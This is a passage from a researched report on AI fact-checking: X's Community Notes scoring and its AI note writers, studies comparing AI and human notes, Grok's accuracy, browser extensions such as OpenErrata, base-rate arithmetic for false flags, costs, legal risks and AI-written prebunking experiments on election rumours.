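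Caulfield read all 82 checks and calls them brilliant, but gives no count of errors. He built the agent and chose which examples to publish, so his report is good evidence that such an agent can produce impressive checks, but only weak evidence of how often it does. He says the output "requires human validation" but saves hours. The agent could not read SynthID, an invisible watermark that some companies' AI tools add to images, so he ran that test himself for a couple of the photos.

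He predicts that by the middle of 2027, every fact-checker will be supervising a largely automated process that works through claims in batches. The time saved depends on how closely the supervisor has to check the results. Confirming the Xbox release date takes a minute with the link at hand, but noticing that an agent has overlooked something could take as long as doing the check from scratch. To measure the agent's error rate, other fact-checkers would have to investigate a random sample of the photos without first seeing its answers.

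## What happened when AI-written fact-checks went live on X?

Caulfield reads his agent's checks himself, but the social network X leaves that job to volunteers. Since September 2025, X has let AI programs propose short fact-checks of posts. Volunteers rate each one, and their ratings determine whether everyone else sees it.

### How X decides which notes to show

X's Community Notes programme began in January 2021 as Birdwatch. A volunteer who thinks a post is misleading writes a note, usually with a link to a source, and other volunteers rate it "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". X shows the note under the post only if raters who usually disagree with each other agree that it is helpful.

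A simple majority vote would let the larger political side push through any note it liked. X's published algorithm instead looks for the values that best predict every rating with the formula

rating = μ + *u* + *n* + *f* × *g*.

Here μ is the average rating, *u* is how generous the rater usually is, and *n* is the note's helpfulness score. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint, *f*, by the note's slant, *g*. The algorithm estimates viewpoints from past ratings, without asking anyone about politics. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that in practice, negative values of *f* match left-leaning raters and positive values right-leaning ones. X displays a note if *n* is above a threshold.

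Suppose 90 right-leaning raters (*f* = 1) find a note helpful, which counts as 1, and 10 left-leaning raters (*f* = −1) find it unhelpful, which counts as 0. If we ignore μ and *u*, *n* + *g* has to equal 1 and *n* − *g* has to equal 0, so *n* is 0.5. A second note that 80 percent of each side finds helpful gets a higher *n*, 0.8, even though a smaller share of all raters found it helpful.

A note effectively needs ten ratings before X will display it and five before X will reject it. Most notes are neither displayed nor rejected. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites an earlier finding that 91 percent of posts with at least one proposed note never display one.

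X also displays only notes that call a post misleading. If readers doubted a true report that the Alder Bridge had closed, a volunteer could write a note confirming the report, but only other raters would see the note. In the sample of posts studied in *Fact-check?*, volunteers wrote 2,981 notes confirming that a post was accurate, and X displayed none of them.

### How AI programs get to write notes

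*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the interface that X opened to AI note writers. A program can request a list of posts, submit notes on them and read the results. Anyone can build such a program, and raters see a label identifying AI-written notes. *World's First AI Community Note* (Nathan Young) describes one of the earliest AI note writers, whose notes got more than 700,000 views in three weeks.

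A new program has to pass an entry test based on its 50 most recent trial notes:

- At least 95 percent of the notes must have working links.
- At least 98 percent must pass an automatic check for abuse.
- A small language model called ClaimOpinion predicts whether raters would find each note helpful, judging by whether it addresses the post's claim without giving an opinion. At least 30 percent of the notes must score above the weakest fifth of notes that X has displayed, and no more than 30 percent may score below the weakest twentieth.

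None of these checks tests whether a note is true. A false note in neutral language with a working link could pass all three. Of the 65 accounts that began the test, 32 published notes for rating and 19 were still active when Miller and colleagues wrote.

After that, a program's daily quota depends on its hit rate:

hit rate = (displayed − rejected) ÷ (displayed + rejected + undecided).

A program with 14 notes displayed, 4 rejected and 82 undecided has a hit rate of 10 percent (the share displayed minus the share rejected), which allows it to write 50 notes a day. A rate of 20 percent allows the maximum of 500. X leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, so that a program doesn't lose quota for writing about posts few people see. By this count, X displays 10.4 percent of volunteers' notes and rejects 9.0 percent, a hit rate of only 1.4 percent.

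X sorts the posts into four feeds by how strongly users seem to want a note. The smallest has about 430 posts a day, each with several requests for a note. The largest has about 24,000, and a single sign of doubt, such as a user asking X's chatbot Grok "is this true?", is enough to put a post there. Programs have to earn access to the larger feeds with good results on the smaller ones.

### X's own AI writer

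The biggest user of the interface is the Community Writer, which X's own Community Notes team built. Miller and colleagues run the programme they are evaluating, and their employer, SpaceXAI, owns X and develops Grok. They have published the Community Writer's code, and X publishes the notes and ratings, so outsiders can check much of what they report. The Community Writer works in four stages:

1. **Choosing posts.** A small model predicts whether a post will end up with a displayed note. It uses the post's text, its likes and views, and the author's history. On the largest feed it discards 83 percent of posts.
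2. **Drafting.** Two versions of Grok, one of them specially trained on Community Notes data, search the web and X. Each can decline to write a note, or write up to three drafts, from which ClaimOpinion picks the best.
3. **Filtering.** One filter predicts whether raters will find the note helpful. Another compares it with 100 recent notes that succeeded and 100 that failed. A third examines screenshots of the post and the cited pages. If a note claims that a photo is old, for example, the same photo has to appear in the source.
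4. **Deleting.** The program reads the ratings every minute and deletes notes that seem unlikely to succeed, sometimes after only three ratings. It may also submit a revised note one or three hours after the original.

Over 28 days in June 2026, the largest feed supplied about 683,000 posts. The Community Writer selected 117,000 of them, drafted notes for 77,000 and submitted notes on 9,000. X displayed notes on 946, or about one in every 720 posts supplied.

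Across all four feeds, the Community Writer produced 41 percent of the notes proposed on X that month and 52 percent of those displayed, but used only 22 percent of the volunteers' ratings. This is an efficient use of volunteers' time, but it is weak evidence of how well the program writes. Unlike most volunteers, the program chooses posts that are likely to get a displayed note and deletes weak notes early, before they use up more ratings.

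Most stages are also designed to win raters' approval. Accuracy depends mainly on the search and the screenshot filter, which Miller and colleagues describe but do not evaluate separately.

### Rated higher, shown less often

Li and Bakker, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran a more independent test. They had worked with members of X's team on *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), which proposed having AI write notes and people rate them. But for this test they built their own AI note writer and ran it through the public interface from November 2025 to January 2026.

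The program used Grok to search the web and X, then had GPT-5-mini decide whether a post needed a note. The program rejected 29 percent of posts as unlikely to mislead anyone and 7 percent for lack of evidence. It published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts, and the two sets together received 108,169 ratings.

Individual raters preferred the AI notes. With "helpful" counted as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, politically neutral raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human ones. The gap was nearly as large among left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones.

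Yet X displayed 13.07 percent of the AI notes, compared with 18.02 percent of the human notes. Li and Bakker attribute this mainly to timing. A volunteer can write a note as soon as a post appears, but X offered posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them. On posts with both kinds of note, 66 percent of the human notes came before the AI note. Earlier notes are visible for longer, so the median human note received 51 ratings and the median AI note 22.

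Having few ratings lowers a note's score even if the ratings are good. The algorithm pulls every score towards zero, and a note needs many ratings to overcome that pull. A simplified version of the calculation is

score = (number of ratings × average rating) ÷ (number of ratings + *k*),

where *k* sets the strength of the pull. With *k* = 5 and an average rating of 0.5, a note with 22 ratings scores 0.41 and one with 51 ratings scores 0.46. If the threshold were 0.43, X would display only the second note, although raters liked both equally.

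To remove this effect, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a given post. The AI notes then scored slightly higher, at 0.21 compared with 0.18. X would have displayed 2.4 percent of them and 1.9 percent of the human notes, a difference that could easily be chance. Both rates are low because few ratings were left.

AI notes had a small advantage over human notes. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, they rated the two equally 71 percent of the time, the AI note higher 16 percent of the time, and the human note higher 13 percent of the time.

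Raters praised the AI notes for good sources more often than they did human notes, and less often called them argumentative or biased. The AI writer's main weakness was correcting posts that didn't need it. Raters chose "note not needed" in 37 percent of critical ratings of AI notes, compared with 26 percent for human notes. In many of the AI cases, the program had taken a joke or an opinion literally. Its advantage was clearest on health claims and conspiracy theories, and it had little or none on posts about AI-generated content.

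### Why the success rates differ

Purnell (2026) analysed every note written from September 2025 to March 2026 and got nearly the opposite result. Purnell wrote the paper, *AI Writers on Community Notes*, for the R Street Institute, an American think tank that generally opposes regulating how platforms moderate content.

| Study | AI notes displayed | Human notes displayed | What was compared |
|---|---|---|---|
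| Li and Bakker | 13.1 percent | 18.0 percent | One AI writer and volunteers, on the same posts |
| Purnell | 18.0 percent | 8.9 percent | 24 AI writers and all volunteers, on any post |
| Miller and colleagues | About 9 percent | – | The Community Writer, counted by post |

The volunteers' success rate was twice as high in Li and Bakker's study as in Purnell's data, most likely because of which posts were included. Every post in Li and Bakker's study had drawn requests for a note, so it probably had plenty of interested raters. The human notes in Purnell's data could be about any post, including obscure ones that few raters saw. The AI writers in Purnell's data got their posts from X's feeds, which gave them an advantage regardless of how good their notes were.

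Purnell also counted notes that X would never have displayed. About 18 percent of the human notes said that a post was *not* misleading, which AI writers can't do in their notes. Excluding those notes raises the volunteers' rate from 8.9 to about 10.9 percent.

The share of notes displayed varies among AI writers partly because the programs themselves differ. The seven busiest in Purnell's study had between 16.9 and 23.5 percent of their notes displayed. The Community Writer's rate is probably lower because it uses much larger feeds, where fewer users have asked for a note. Miller and colleagues also recorded the results on 30 June, a day after their study period ended, when some notes were still collecting ratings.

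Purnell prefers a different measure, the share of notes displayed among those that X either displayed or rejected. By this measure, AI writers succeeded 88.8 percent of the time and volunteers 68.5 percent. But only 6,391 of the 31,464 AI notes had reached either result. Purnell estimates that X would have displayed about 6,200 more if enough people had rated them, assuming notes with few ratings are as good as the rest. That assumption seems optimistic, because raters may have ignored many of those notes because they were uninteresting or unnecessary.

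Li and Bakker's comparison is the best evidence on the quality of the writing, because the posts were the same for both groups. But it covers only one AI writer, which used a fairly cheap model to write its notes.

### Does "helpful" mean true?

All of these success rates measure raters' approval, not accuracy. X can display a false note if raters on both sides believe it. One side's dislike can also keep a true note hidden, and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) found that accurate, well-sourced notes about politically charged events often went unpublished.

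The main direct check of accuracy is reassuring, but it concerns notes that people wrote. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which 97 percent of the notes examined on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. Medical professionals judged the notes, according to *Needs More Ratings*. Vaccines also have plenty of good sources, so the figure might be lower for breaking news or politics.

None of the three studies of AI notes had experts check whether the notes were true. In Li and Bakker's study, raters marked notes as "incorrect" in 24 percent of critical ratings for AI notes and 23 percent for human notes. These similar rates don't suggest a difference in accuracy, but the raters were volunteers who may not have checked the facts themselves.

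Reporters have found individual errors in the AI-written notes. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes one that dated a September 2025 incident to "after Trump's presidency ended in January 2021", evidently because the program relied on outdated information. Raters kept that note from being displayed.

A false note can spread even if X never displays it. In October 2025, the television channel MSNBC posted video of a large protest in Boston, and an AI writer proposed a note falsely claiming that the video was from 2017. X never displayed the note, but users spread screenshots of the draft, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post he later deleted. The program eventually corrected itself.

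A program trained on past ratings will learn to be accurate if raters notice errors, but it may also learn to cite sources they recognise and to avoid claims that annoy either side. Experts could measure the notes' accuracy by checking a random sample of displayed notes without knowing which ones AI wrote. X publishes all the notes, so outsiders could do this without its help.

### Are AI writers crowding out volunteers?

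AI writers' share of displayed notes has grown quickly. CJR put it at between 5 and 10 percent a day in autumn 2025. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 percent of all visible notes, according to the news site Indicator. Indicator warns that a few operators now have much of the power that X promised to its users, and that the choice of topics and languages reflects how those operators set up their programs. Volunteers might also lose interest if a program always writes the note first, and X needs them to rate notes as well as write them.

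Keith Coleman, who oversees Community Notes at X, told Indicator that people "clearly value notes from AI writers" and that the most active volunteers had asked for features to support them. Purnell found that human notes held steady at about 62,000 to 70,000 a month from October 2025 to February 2026. Miller and colleagues argue that AI notes add to human ones. Of the posts with a displayed note in June, 42 percent had no human note and 30 percent had no AI note.

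The 42 percent figure doesn't settle whether AI notes crowd out volunteers' notes, because some volunteers may have decided not to write one after seeing an AI note. Miller and colleagues interpret this as satisfaction with the AI note, but it could also be a sign of crowding out.

Their other figures suggest a modest decline in displayed human notes. The number of notes displayed per day rose by 86 percent between September 2025 and September 2026, so for every 100 displayed before AI writers arrived, 186 were displayed a year later. If AI wrote at least 52 percent of those 186, the Community Writer's share in June, people wrote at most 89, down from 100. Some of the missing human notes may have been duplicates of AI ones.

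Losing volunteers would matter most where AI writers are weak. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* argues that people are better at covering breaking news and niche subjects, and at noticing topics that AI writers overlook. In June, the largest feed contained only 73 percent of the posts where a volunteer's note was displayed, so a program using that feed would have missed the rest. X is also testing collaborative notes, in which AI writes a draft and contributors rate it (*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026)).

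### Grok's answers, which nobody reviews

X users can also get a fact-check by tagging Grok under a post. Grok replies in public, usually within about a minute, and nobody rates the answer first. *Fact-check?* examined 29,294 posts that people had asked Grok to check in January and February 2026. Only 3.3 percent of them had a displayed Community Note, and the median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok.

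In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) studied about 1.67 million fact-checking requests that people sent to Grok and a rival bot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok's ratings agreed with those of professional fact-checkers 54.5 percent of the time and Perplexity's 57.7 percent, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0 percent of the time.

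A later version, cited in *Fact-check?*, uses 188 posts and shows a smaller gap. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 percent of the time, while fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3 percent of the time. By this measure, Grok differed from fact-checkers about as much as they differed from one another. That is better than being wrong 42 percent of the time, but with this much disagreement, a single answer from Grok shouldn't be relied on much.

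The bots' disagreements show that some of their answers were wrong, regardless of what the fact-checkers thought. On posts that both bots rated, one called the claim true and the other called it false 13.6 percent of the time. At least one bot was wrong in each of those cases, so at least about 7 percent of their combined answers on these posts were errors, not counting any posts where both gave the same wrong answer.

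Grok's answers are also hard to check. In the sample from early 2026, only 30 percent of them named a source or gave a link. Another 60 percent referred vaguely to "reports" or searches, and the rest offered no evidence. Every AI-written note in Purnell's data had at least one link.

Wars are a hard test because so much of the material is new or fake. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined Grok's answers in the first days of the June 2025 conflict. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) looked at the war that began in February 2026 and found that Grok sometimes failed to identify manipulated material but gave accurate answers in other cases, citing professional fact-checkers. Grok mentioned Factnameh, ASL19's own Persian-language fact-checking service, 560 times in the first 40 days. ASL19 therefore has an interest in this result, but the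 pattern is consistent with the PolitiFact test, in which models did far better when given a fact-checker's article.

A wrong answer from Grok usually does less harm than a wrong Community Note would, because few people see it. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (*Asking Grok*, 2026) studied 169,137 exchanges from spring 2025 and found that the replies rarely reached anyone beyond the person who asked. They see Grok as a fast first step that complements Community Notes, partly because the two mostly deal with different posts.

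Others suspect that Grok is replacing the notes. Indicator describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who used the three months before Grok joined X in March 2025 to project later Community Notes activity. Over the next three months, requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below the projection. Renault and colleagues saw a similar drop in proposed notes but say their data don't show that Grok caused it. The drop began months before the first AI note writer appeared, so a simple before-and-after comparison could wrongly attribute it to AI writers.

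Grok and Community Notes also overlap. The Community Writer uses Grok to write its notes, and 2.6 percent of the human notes in Li and Bakker's study linked to Grok. A volunteer who checks one of the Community Writer's notes by asking Grok is using a model closely related to the one that wrote it, so both may well make the same mistake.

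## Could every web page be checked as people read it?

X's Community Notes cover only posts on X. Someone who reads the Alder Bridge item on a newspaper's website has to check its claims without help, and most readers won't. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes having AI check text across the web and show the results beside it. Programmers have already released a few small browser extensions that try to do this.

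### What Forethought proposes

Forethought, a research group concerned with the transition to advanced AI, has proposed "community notes for everything", which would extend X's system to any website. An AI program would write a note on a doubtful claim, and another would predict whether a large majority of readers would find it helpful. If it predicted that they would, the note would appear in a small card next to the text, and readers' ratings would later confirm or correct the prediction. Readers would get notes much sooner than on X, where notes appear only after people have rated them, but the earliest readers would rely on AI alone.

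"Rhetoric highlighting" deals with text that misleads without stating anything false. The software would list a page's explicit and implied claims, fetch the works it cites, and look for problems such as selective quotation or a misused statistic. It would underline the most serious problems and explain each in a line. In the Alder Bridge item, it might flag the word "since", which suggests that the budget cut caused the accidents. Forethought also suggests a version for writers, who could fix such problems before publishing.

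"Reliability tracking" would rate people and organisations. The software would collect someone's past statements, sort a sample into factual claims, predictions and promises, and score each kind separately. A reader might learn that a council leader usually gets figures right but rarely completes promised repairs on time. Vague statements are hard to score, and people could protect their ratings by deleting old mistakes or saying only safe things. Forethought therefore suggests also tracking who deletes statements and who makes interesting ones.

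These are sketches, and Forethought reports no tests of them. It considers all three technically feasible but thinks it will be harder to get people to use such tools and to trust the good ones.

### Checking a sentence on request

Young (2025), in *Introducing "Is this true?"*, describes an extension that he and a colleague built in about a week. The reader highlights a sentence and right-clicks, and the extension sends the sentence to Perplexity, an AI search service. A box then appears with some context and one of four labels:

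- "Almost certainly true", for plain facts
- "Requires more context", for opinions and statements that depend on the situation
- "I don't know", for predictions and other questions the model can't settle
- "Recommended context", for statements that seem wrong or leave out something vital

None of the labels is "false". Young argues that a statement can be inaccurate in many ways and that readers differ in which ones they care about. He also expects people to "really hate" it when a tool wrongly calls something false. But his cautious wording makes different problems look the same. "Recommended context" is meant to label both an outdated claim about who is prime minister and the disputed claim that COVID-19 came from a laboratory.

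*Fact Sentinel*, another extension, gives a verdict and a confidence score for selected text, and can scan pages automatically. Automatic scanning raises a privacy problem, because the extension has to read whatever the user opens. Even Young's tool asks for permission to read all data on every page because, he says, this was the quickest way to make it work.

### How OpenErrata checks a whole post

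OpenErrata underlines errors in posts on a few sites, including LessWrong, a discussion forum, and Substack, a newsletter platform. A programmer who goes by lc released it on LessWrong in February 2026, after about five days of work. It works as follows:

1. A user with an OpenAI account key requests a check, or a shared queue picks up a popular post.
2. An AI agent reads the entire post, decides which claims to investigate and searches the web.
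3. The agent returns each incorrect claim with its position in the text, an explanation and sources.
4. The extension underlines those claims in red. It also saves the result, so later visitors see the corrections without paying for a new check.

Most of the checkers described so far split a text into claims and check each one separately. lc gives the agent the whole post in a single call because the meaning of a claim often depends on the paragraphs around it. For example, a claim about "accidents on it" wouldn't need to be rewritten to name the Alder Bridge.

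According to *OpenErrata*, ZeroPath's page for the extension in Google's Chrome store, the agent flags only claims with concrete evidence against them and leaves disputed claims, jokes and ambiguous statements alone. So if it found no report about cracks in the bridge, it should leave that claim unmarked. This is a sensible rule for news, where evidence is often missing, but a reader can't tell whether the agent confirmed an unmarked claim or couldn't settle it.

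A single check also misses errors. When lc deleted the saved results and ran the agent again, it often found different errors, which lc also considered valid. If each run independently caught half of the errors in a post, three runs would catch 88 percent of them, but they would cost three times as much and each could add wrong corrections.

### What LessWrong readers objected to

lc illustrated the announcement with some of the tool's first corrections, and readers disputed several of them. One correction objected that an announcement was about eight months old, not "almost one year". A commenter called this borderline pedantry, since the date hardly mattered to the post's argument. lc replied that the example was there to show what the tool's output was really like.

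Other corrections were wrong or gave a wrong reason. One author pointed out that a chart just below the disputed sentence supported it, and guessed that the model couldn't see the chart. Another correction said that a study published on 12 November had not come out "earlier this month", because the post was from January. The post was from 3 December, so the study had still come out the month before, but a reader who noticed the mistake about the post's date would have had good reason to dismiss the correction.

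The harshest critic was more worried about the work such tools create for authors. While testing OpenErrata, lc had publicly asked a writer whether one of its corrections was accurate, and the writer said it wasn't. The critic argued that such a public question forces an author to either spend time replying or appear to ignore a valid objection. lc said the question was only about the output of a brand-new tool. The critic's point would still apply if thousands of people used the tool, because a model can produce in seconds an objection that takes an author an hour to answer.

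Another commenter thought LessWrong was one of the worst places to start, because its users often write about new ideas and language models tend to reject anything that sounds unusual. ChatGPT had told this commenter that a surgical procedure they had already had was "probably not" possible. OpenErrata's rule about concrete evidence should help with claims that are merely surprising, but it would help less if the model wrongly treated an older source as evidence against a new result.

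It is unclear how often the corrections are wrong. The critic suspected lc of choosing favourable examples. lc said the earlier corrections had been just as good and invited readers to check the public records, but nobody in the discussion reported doing so.

### Why most flags could be wrong

Even an accurate checker can be wrong about most of the claims it flags if most of the text it checks is true. Suppose 20 of 1,000 claims are false, and a checker flags 90 percent of the false claims and 5 percent of the true ones. It raises 18 correct flags and 49 wrong ones, so only 27 percent of its flags are right. If it flagged only 1 percent of the true claims, about 65 percent of its flags would be right.

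The general formula is

share of flags that are right = *cb* / (*cb* + *a*(1 − *b*)).

Here *b* is the share of claims that are false (the *base rate*), *c* is the share of false claims that the checker catches, and *a* is the share of true claims that it flags. The table keeps *c* at 90 percent.

| Base rate | Flags that are right, with 5 percent of true claims flagged | Flags that are right, with 1 percent of true claims flagged |
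|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 15 percent | 48 percent |
| 2 percent | 27 percent | 65 percent |
| 5 percent | 49 percent | 83 percent |
| 20 percent | 82 percent | 96 percent |
| 75 percent | 98 percent | over 99 percent |

The bottom row resembles a test built from fact-checkers' verdicts, while the top rows are closer to ordinary reading. A checker could score almost perfectly on the test and still be wrong most of the time in a browser.

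Readers would notice the checker's mistakes. If it wrongly flags 5 percent of true claims, a page with 20 true claims has a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one wrong flag. At 1 percent, the chance is 18 percent. These figures assume that the errors are independent. In practice, one misunderstanding could produce several wrong flags on the same page, so fewer pages would be affected, but some of them badly.

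Having a second checker confirm each flag helps much less when the two checkers tend to make the same errors. If two checkers like the one with the 5 percent false-alarm rate made independent errors, 87 percent of the flags they agreed on would be right. If their errors were correlated at 0.6, as they were for the most similar pair of models in Kohli's study, only 36 percent would be right.

A stricter threshold is more promising if the developer accepts missing more false claims. A checker that caught half of the 20 false claims and wrongly flagged one true claim in 1,000 would raise about 11 flags, 10 of them correct. OpenErrata's rule is meant to strike this kind of balance, but no published error rate shows whether it does.

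### How common are errors in practice?

Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, estimated how often facts in Wikipedia contradict each other. Their system, CLAIRE, takes a fact and searches the rest of Wikipedia for anything that contradicts it. It flagged 44 of 700 randomly chosen facts, and people confirmed that 23 of those were contradicted elsewhere. This suggests that at least 3.3 percent of Wikipedia's facts conflict with another, with a margin of error of 1.7 percentage points.

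In this real sample, nearly half of CLAIRE's flags were false alarms, even though it flagged only about 3 percent of the facts that had no confirmed contradiction. The 3.3 percent contradiction rate is only a rough guide to how many facts are false, because the error may be in the other article, and mistakes that no article contradicts aren't counted. Many websites probably have higher error rates than Wikipedia, where volunteers constantly correct one another.

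In *AI finds errors in 90% of Wikipedia's best articles*, Bayer (2025), a longtime Wikipedia editor, asked ChatGPT every day for 31 days to find at least one error in the article featured on the site's main page. These articles had already passed a review for accuracy, but ChatGPT found a valid error in 28 of the 31. One was a skyscraper's floor count that an apparent vandal had changed in 2020. Others were minor, such as converting 5 miles to 10 kilometres.

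Bayer confirmed 38 of the 56 errors that ChatGPT reported, or 68 percent. This is better than CLAIRE's result, perhaps because ChatGPT could pick its one or two strongest objections from a long article, while CLAIRE had to judge every fact it was given. A browser tool could likewise show only its highest-confidence flags. But Bayer's prompt assumed that every article contained an error, which would make a model more likely to invent one for a flawless page.

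In one false alarm, ChatGPT reported missing text that displayed normally, apparently because it had received a garbled copy of the page. In another, it rejected a sales figure for the video game *Terraria* because the cited article was about a different game, although the article did give the figure. Bayer often had to study a subject at length before judging an alleged error, which most readers wouldn't do.

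### What would it cost?

Forethought estimates that deciding whether a post needs a note and writing one takes about 1,000 tokens, at a cost of 1 to 10 cents with a high-quality model. Rhetoric highlighting costs more. A person might read 30 pages of 20 sentences in an hour, and the software might call a model five times per sentence, using 1,000 tokens each time:

30 × 20 × 5 × 1,000 = 3 million tokens.

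This would cost at least $1, and perhaps tens or hundreds of dollars with more expensive models. Forethought says its assumption about the number of calls is probably too high, but still considers constant checking too expensive for most people.

The estimates are nearly a year old, and prices have fallen quickly since. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, find that the cost of reaching a given score on a test falls about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of 5-fold to 10-fold a year. The table applies the highest and lowest of these rates for one year.

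| | Forethought's estimate | After a 5-fold fall | After a 13-fold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One post | 1 to 10 cents | 0.2 to 2 cents | 0.1 to 0.8 cents |
| One hour of reading | At least $1 | At least 20 cents | At least 8 cents |

For someone who reads for an hour a day, the minimum cost would fall from $365 a year to between $28 and $73. That is roughly the price of a cheap subscription, so cost is no longer a decisive objection to the simplest version. But the fall applies only to a fixed level of performance, so a developer who always switches to the best model may save nothing. Roodman and Bye found that the decline slows to about 5-fold a year once a level of performance is two years old.

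Checking facts also requires searches, which don't necessarily get cheaper when models do. Searches made up about 12 of the 18 cents it cost to check each article with Huang and colleagues' agent. Even if the model were free, checking ten such articles would cost about $1.20.

### Everything, popular pages or only what readers doubt?

Sharing a check's results among readers removes most of the cost per reader. An 18-cent check of an article with 10,000 readers costs about 0.002 cents per reader. Forethought therefore recommends starting with text that many people will read or that matters a great deal, and OpenErrata similarly queues popular posts. At that scale, a publisher or platform could also afford to have a person review each flag before readers see it. In the earlier example, the reviewer would have to examine 67 flags instead of all 1,000 claims.

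Semnani and colleagues tested this division of labour by building CLAIRE into a browser extension for Wikipedia editors. Eight experienced editors found 65 percent more inconsistencies per hour with the extension than with search engines, chatbots or any other tool they chose. The researchers chose articles they knew contained several inconsistencies, so the extension would probably save less time on an average page.

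Popularity is a poor guide to which pages need checking, though. The Alder Bridge item might have only a few hundred readers, so it would never reach the front of a queue ordered by popularity, but all of them need to know whether the bridge is open. A saved result can also go out of date when the author edits the page or the bridge reopens. lc limits OpenErrata to certain sites partly because every new comment on a page could otherwise trigger another check.

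Checking on request suits small local stories better. It also reduces the share of flags that are false alarms, provided readers are good at choosing what to doubt. If 20 percent of the claims they asked about were false, 82 percent of the flags in the earlier example would be right, compared with 27 percent when every claim is checked. But readers won't ask about a false claim that seems obviously true to them, so only automatic checking could catch it.

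The best arrangement for now is probably to check widely read pages once, with a person reviewing the flags, and to check other pages on request. Automatically flagging everything else would require a false-alarm rate well below 1 percent, which none of these tools has demonstrated.

Shared checking also needs many users. The Chrome store listed only 19 users for OpenErrata in a version from March 2026. Commenters on LessWrong recalled earlier projects that let people annotate any web page, such as Hypothes.is, but none became a normal part of browsing. Forethought proposes building the checks into platforms and browsers that people already use. That would give the checks enough users, but it would also show one company's errors to millions of readers.

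### Appeals and lawsuits

An author whose sentence is wrongly underlined in red needs a way to remove the line. lc plans an appeal process run entirely by AI, in which anyone could argue that a correction was wrong or point out errors the tool had missed. The result of an appeal would change what every user sees. lc thinks it should be possible to make the process resistant to manipulation as the tool improves.

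Handling authors' appeals automatically will be difficult. An author with a reputation to protect can try one argument after another until one changes the model's verdict. The model may also repeat its mistake on appeal, especially if its information is out of date. It would be safer to reopen a case only when the author supplies new evidence, such as a council's closure notice, and to have a person review disputes about popular pages.

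Other commenters wanted users to vote on corrections, or to choose among competing checkers that earn their reputations through ratings like those on Community Notes. lc liked the idea of letting users plug in different checkers and comparing them on the same tests. Voting would catch obvious mistakes, but readers could also vote down a correct flag because they didn't like it.

Some authors may sue instead. Forethought raises this risk for reliability tracking and suggests that developers publish their method and make clear that they are only reporting its results. A German ruling casts doubt on that defence. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) reports that the court held Google responsible for its AI search summaries because they were Google's own words. The summaries had falsely linked two local publishers to scams, according to So's *Google pushes back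 against major Munich court ruling* (2026), and Google is contesting the decision.

In the United States, a court refused in July 2026 to dismiss the conservative activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit against Google, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The ruling lets the case proceed but doesn't decide whether Google is liable. Both cases concern a search company's statements about people and businesses, not corrections to an article. A flag that quotes one sentence and links to evidence against it is probably easier to defend than a low reliability score for a named journalist, and it gives the journalist something specific to answer.

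## Do AI fact-checks leave readers better informed?

An AI fact-check can help or harm readers, depending on whether it is correct and whether they believe it. Researchers have studied this by showing people AI-written text about true and false claims and measuring how their beliefs change.

### Warning voters before they read a rumour

In October 2026, Washington University in St. Louis and Caltech announced that AI can help counter election misinformation. *Using AI to fight election misinformation works, WashU research finds* (Savat, 2026) reports that the study appeared in *Royal Society Open Science*. An earlier version of the paper, *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2024), describes the experiment in detail.

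An experiment in August 2024 tested *prebunking*, which means warning people about a false claim before they come across it. Each of 4,293 registered American voters read two articles. The second, from the right-wing site Breitbart, promoted one of five election rumours, such as one about hacked voting technology. About half of the voters first read a rebuttal of that rumour, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written using the Breitbart article and official information on election security. The rest first read an AI-written article about remote work.

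The voters rated their confidence in the rumour from 0 to 10. The average rose from 4.89 to 5.32 among those who read no rebuttal and fell from 4.85 to 4.78 among those who read one. The rebuttal therefore made a difference of about half a point, mostly by cancelling out the effect of the Breitbart article. The effect was smaller a week later but still significant, and it was similar across political parties.

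The rebuttals also reduced the fall in voters' confidence in the national vote count by about 0.2 points. Caltech's *Using AI to thwart election misinformation* describes this effect as still measurable a week later, but in the 2024 version of the paper the effect was no longer significant after a week.

In a second experiment, the same team tested 5,432 voters in the last two weeks before the election. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* that belief in the rumours was still lower when they asked again in mid-November. A plain article reduced belief about as much as a chatbot did.

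Both experiments are good evidence that AI can write effective warnings about known rumours. But the researchers chose the rumours and supplied the facts, so the model never had to work out what was true. Purely automatic rebuttals seemed to work as well as the one experts had reviewed, but the comparison is weak because the reviewed one covered a different rumour.

### When ChatGPT checked the headlines

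The results were much worse in an earlier experiment where the AI had to reach its own verdicts. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues showed 40 political headlines, half of them true, to 2,159 Americans (*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, 2023; published in *PNAS* in 2024). Some participants saw only the headlines, while others also saw ChatGPT 3.5's answer when asked whether each headline was likely to be true.

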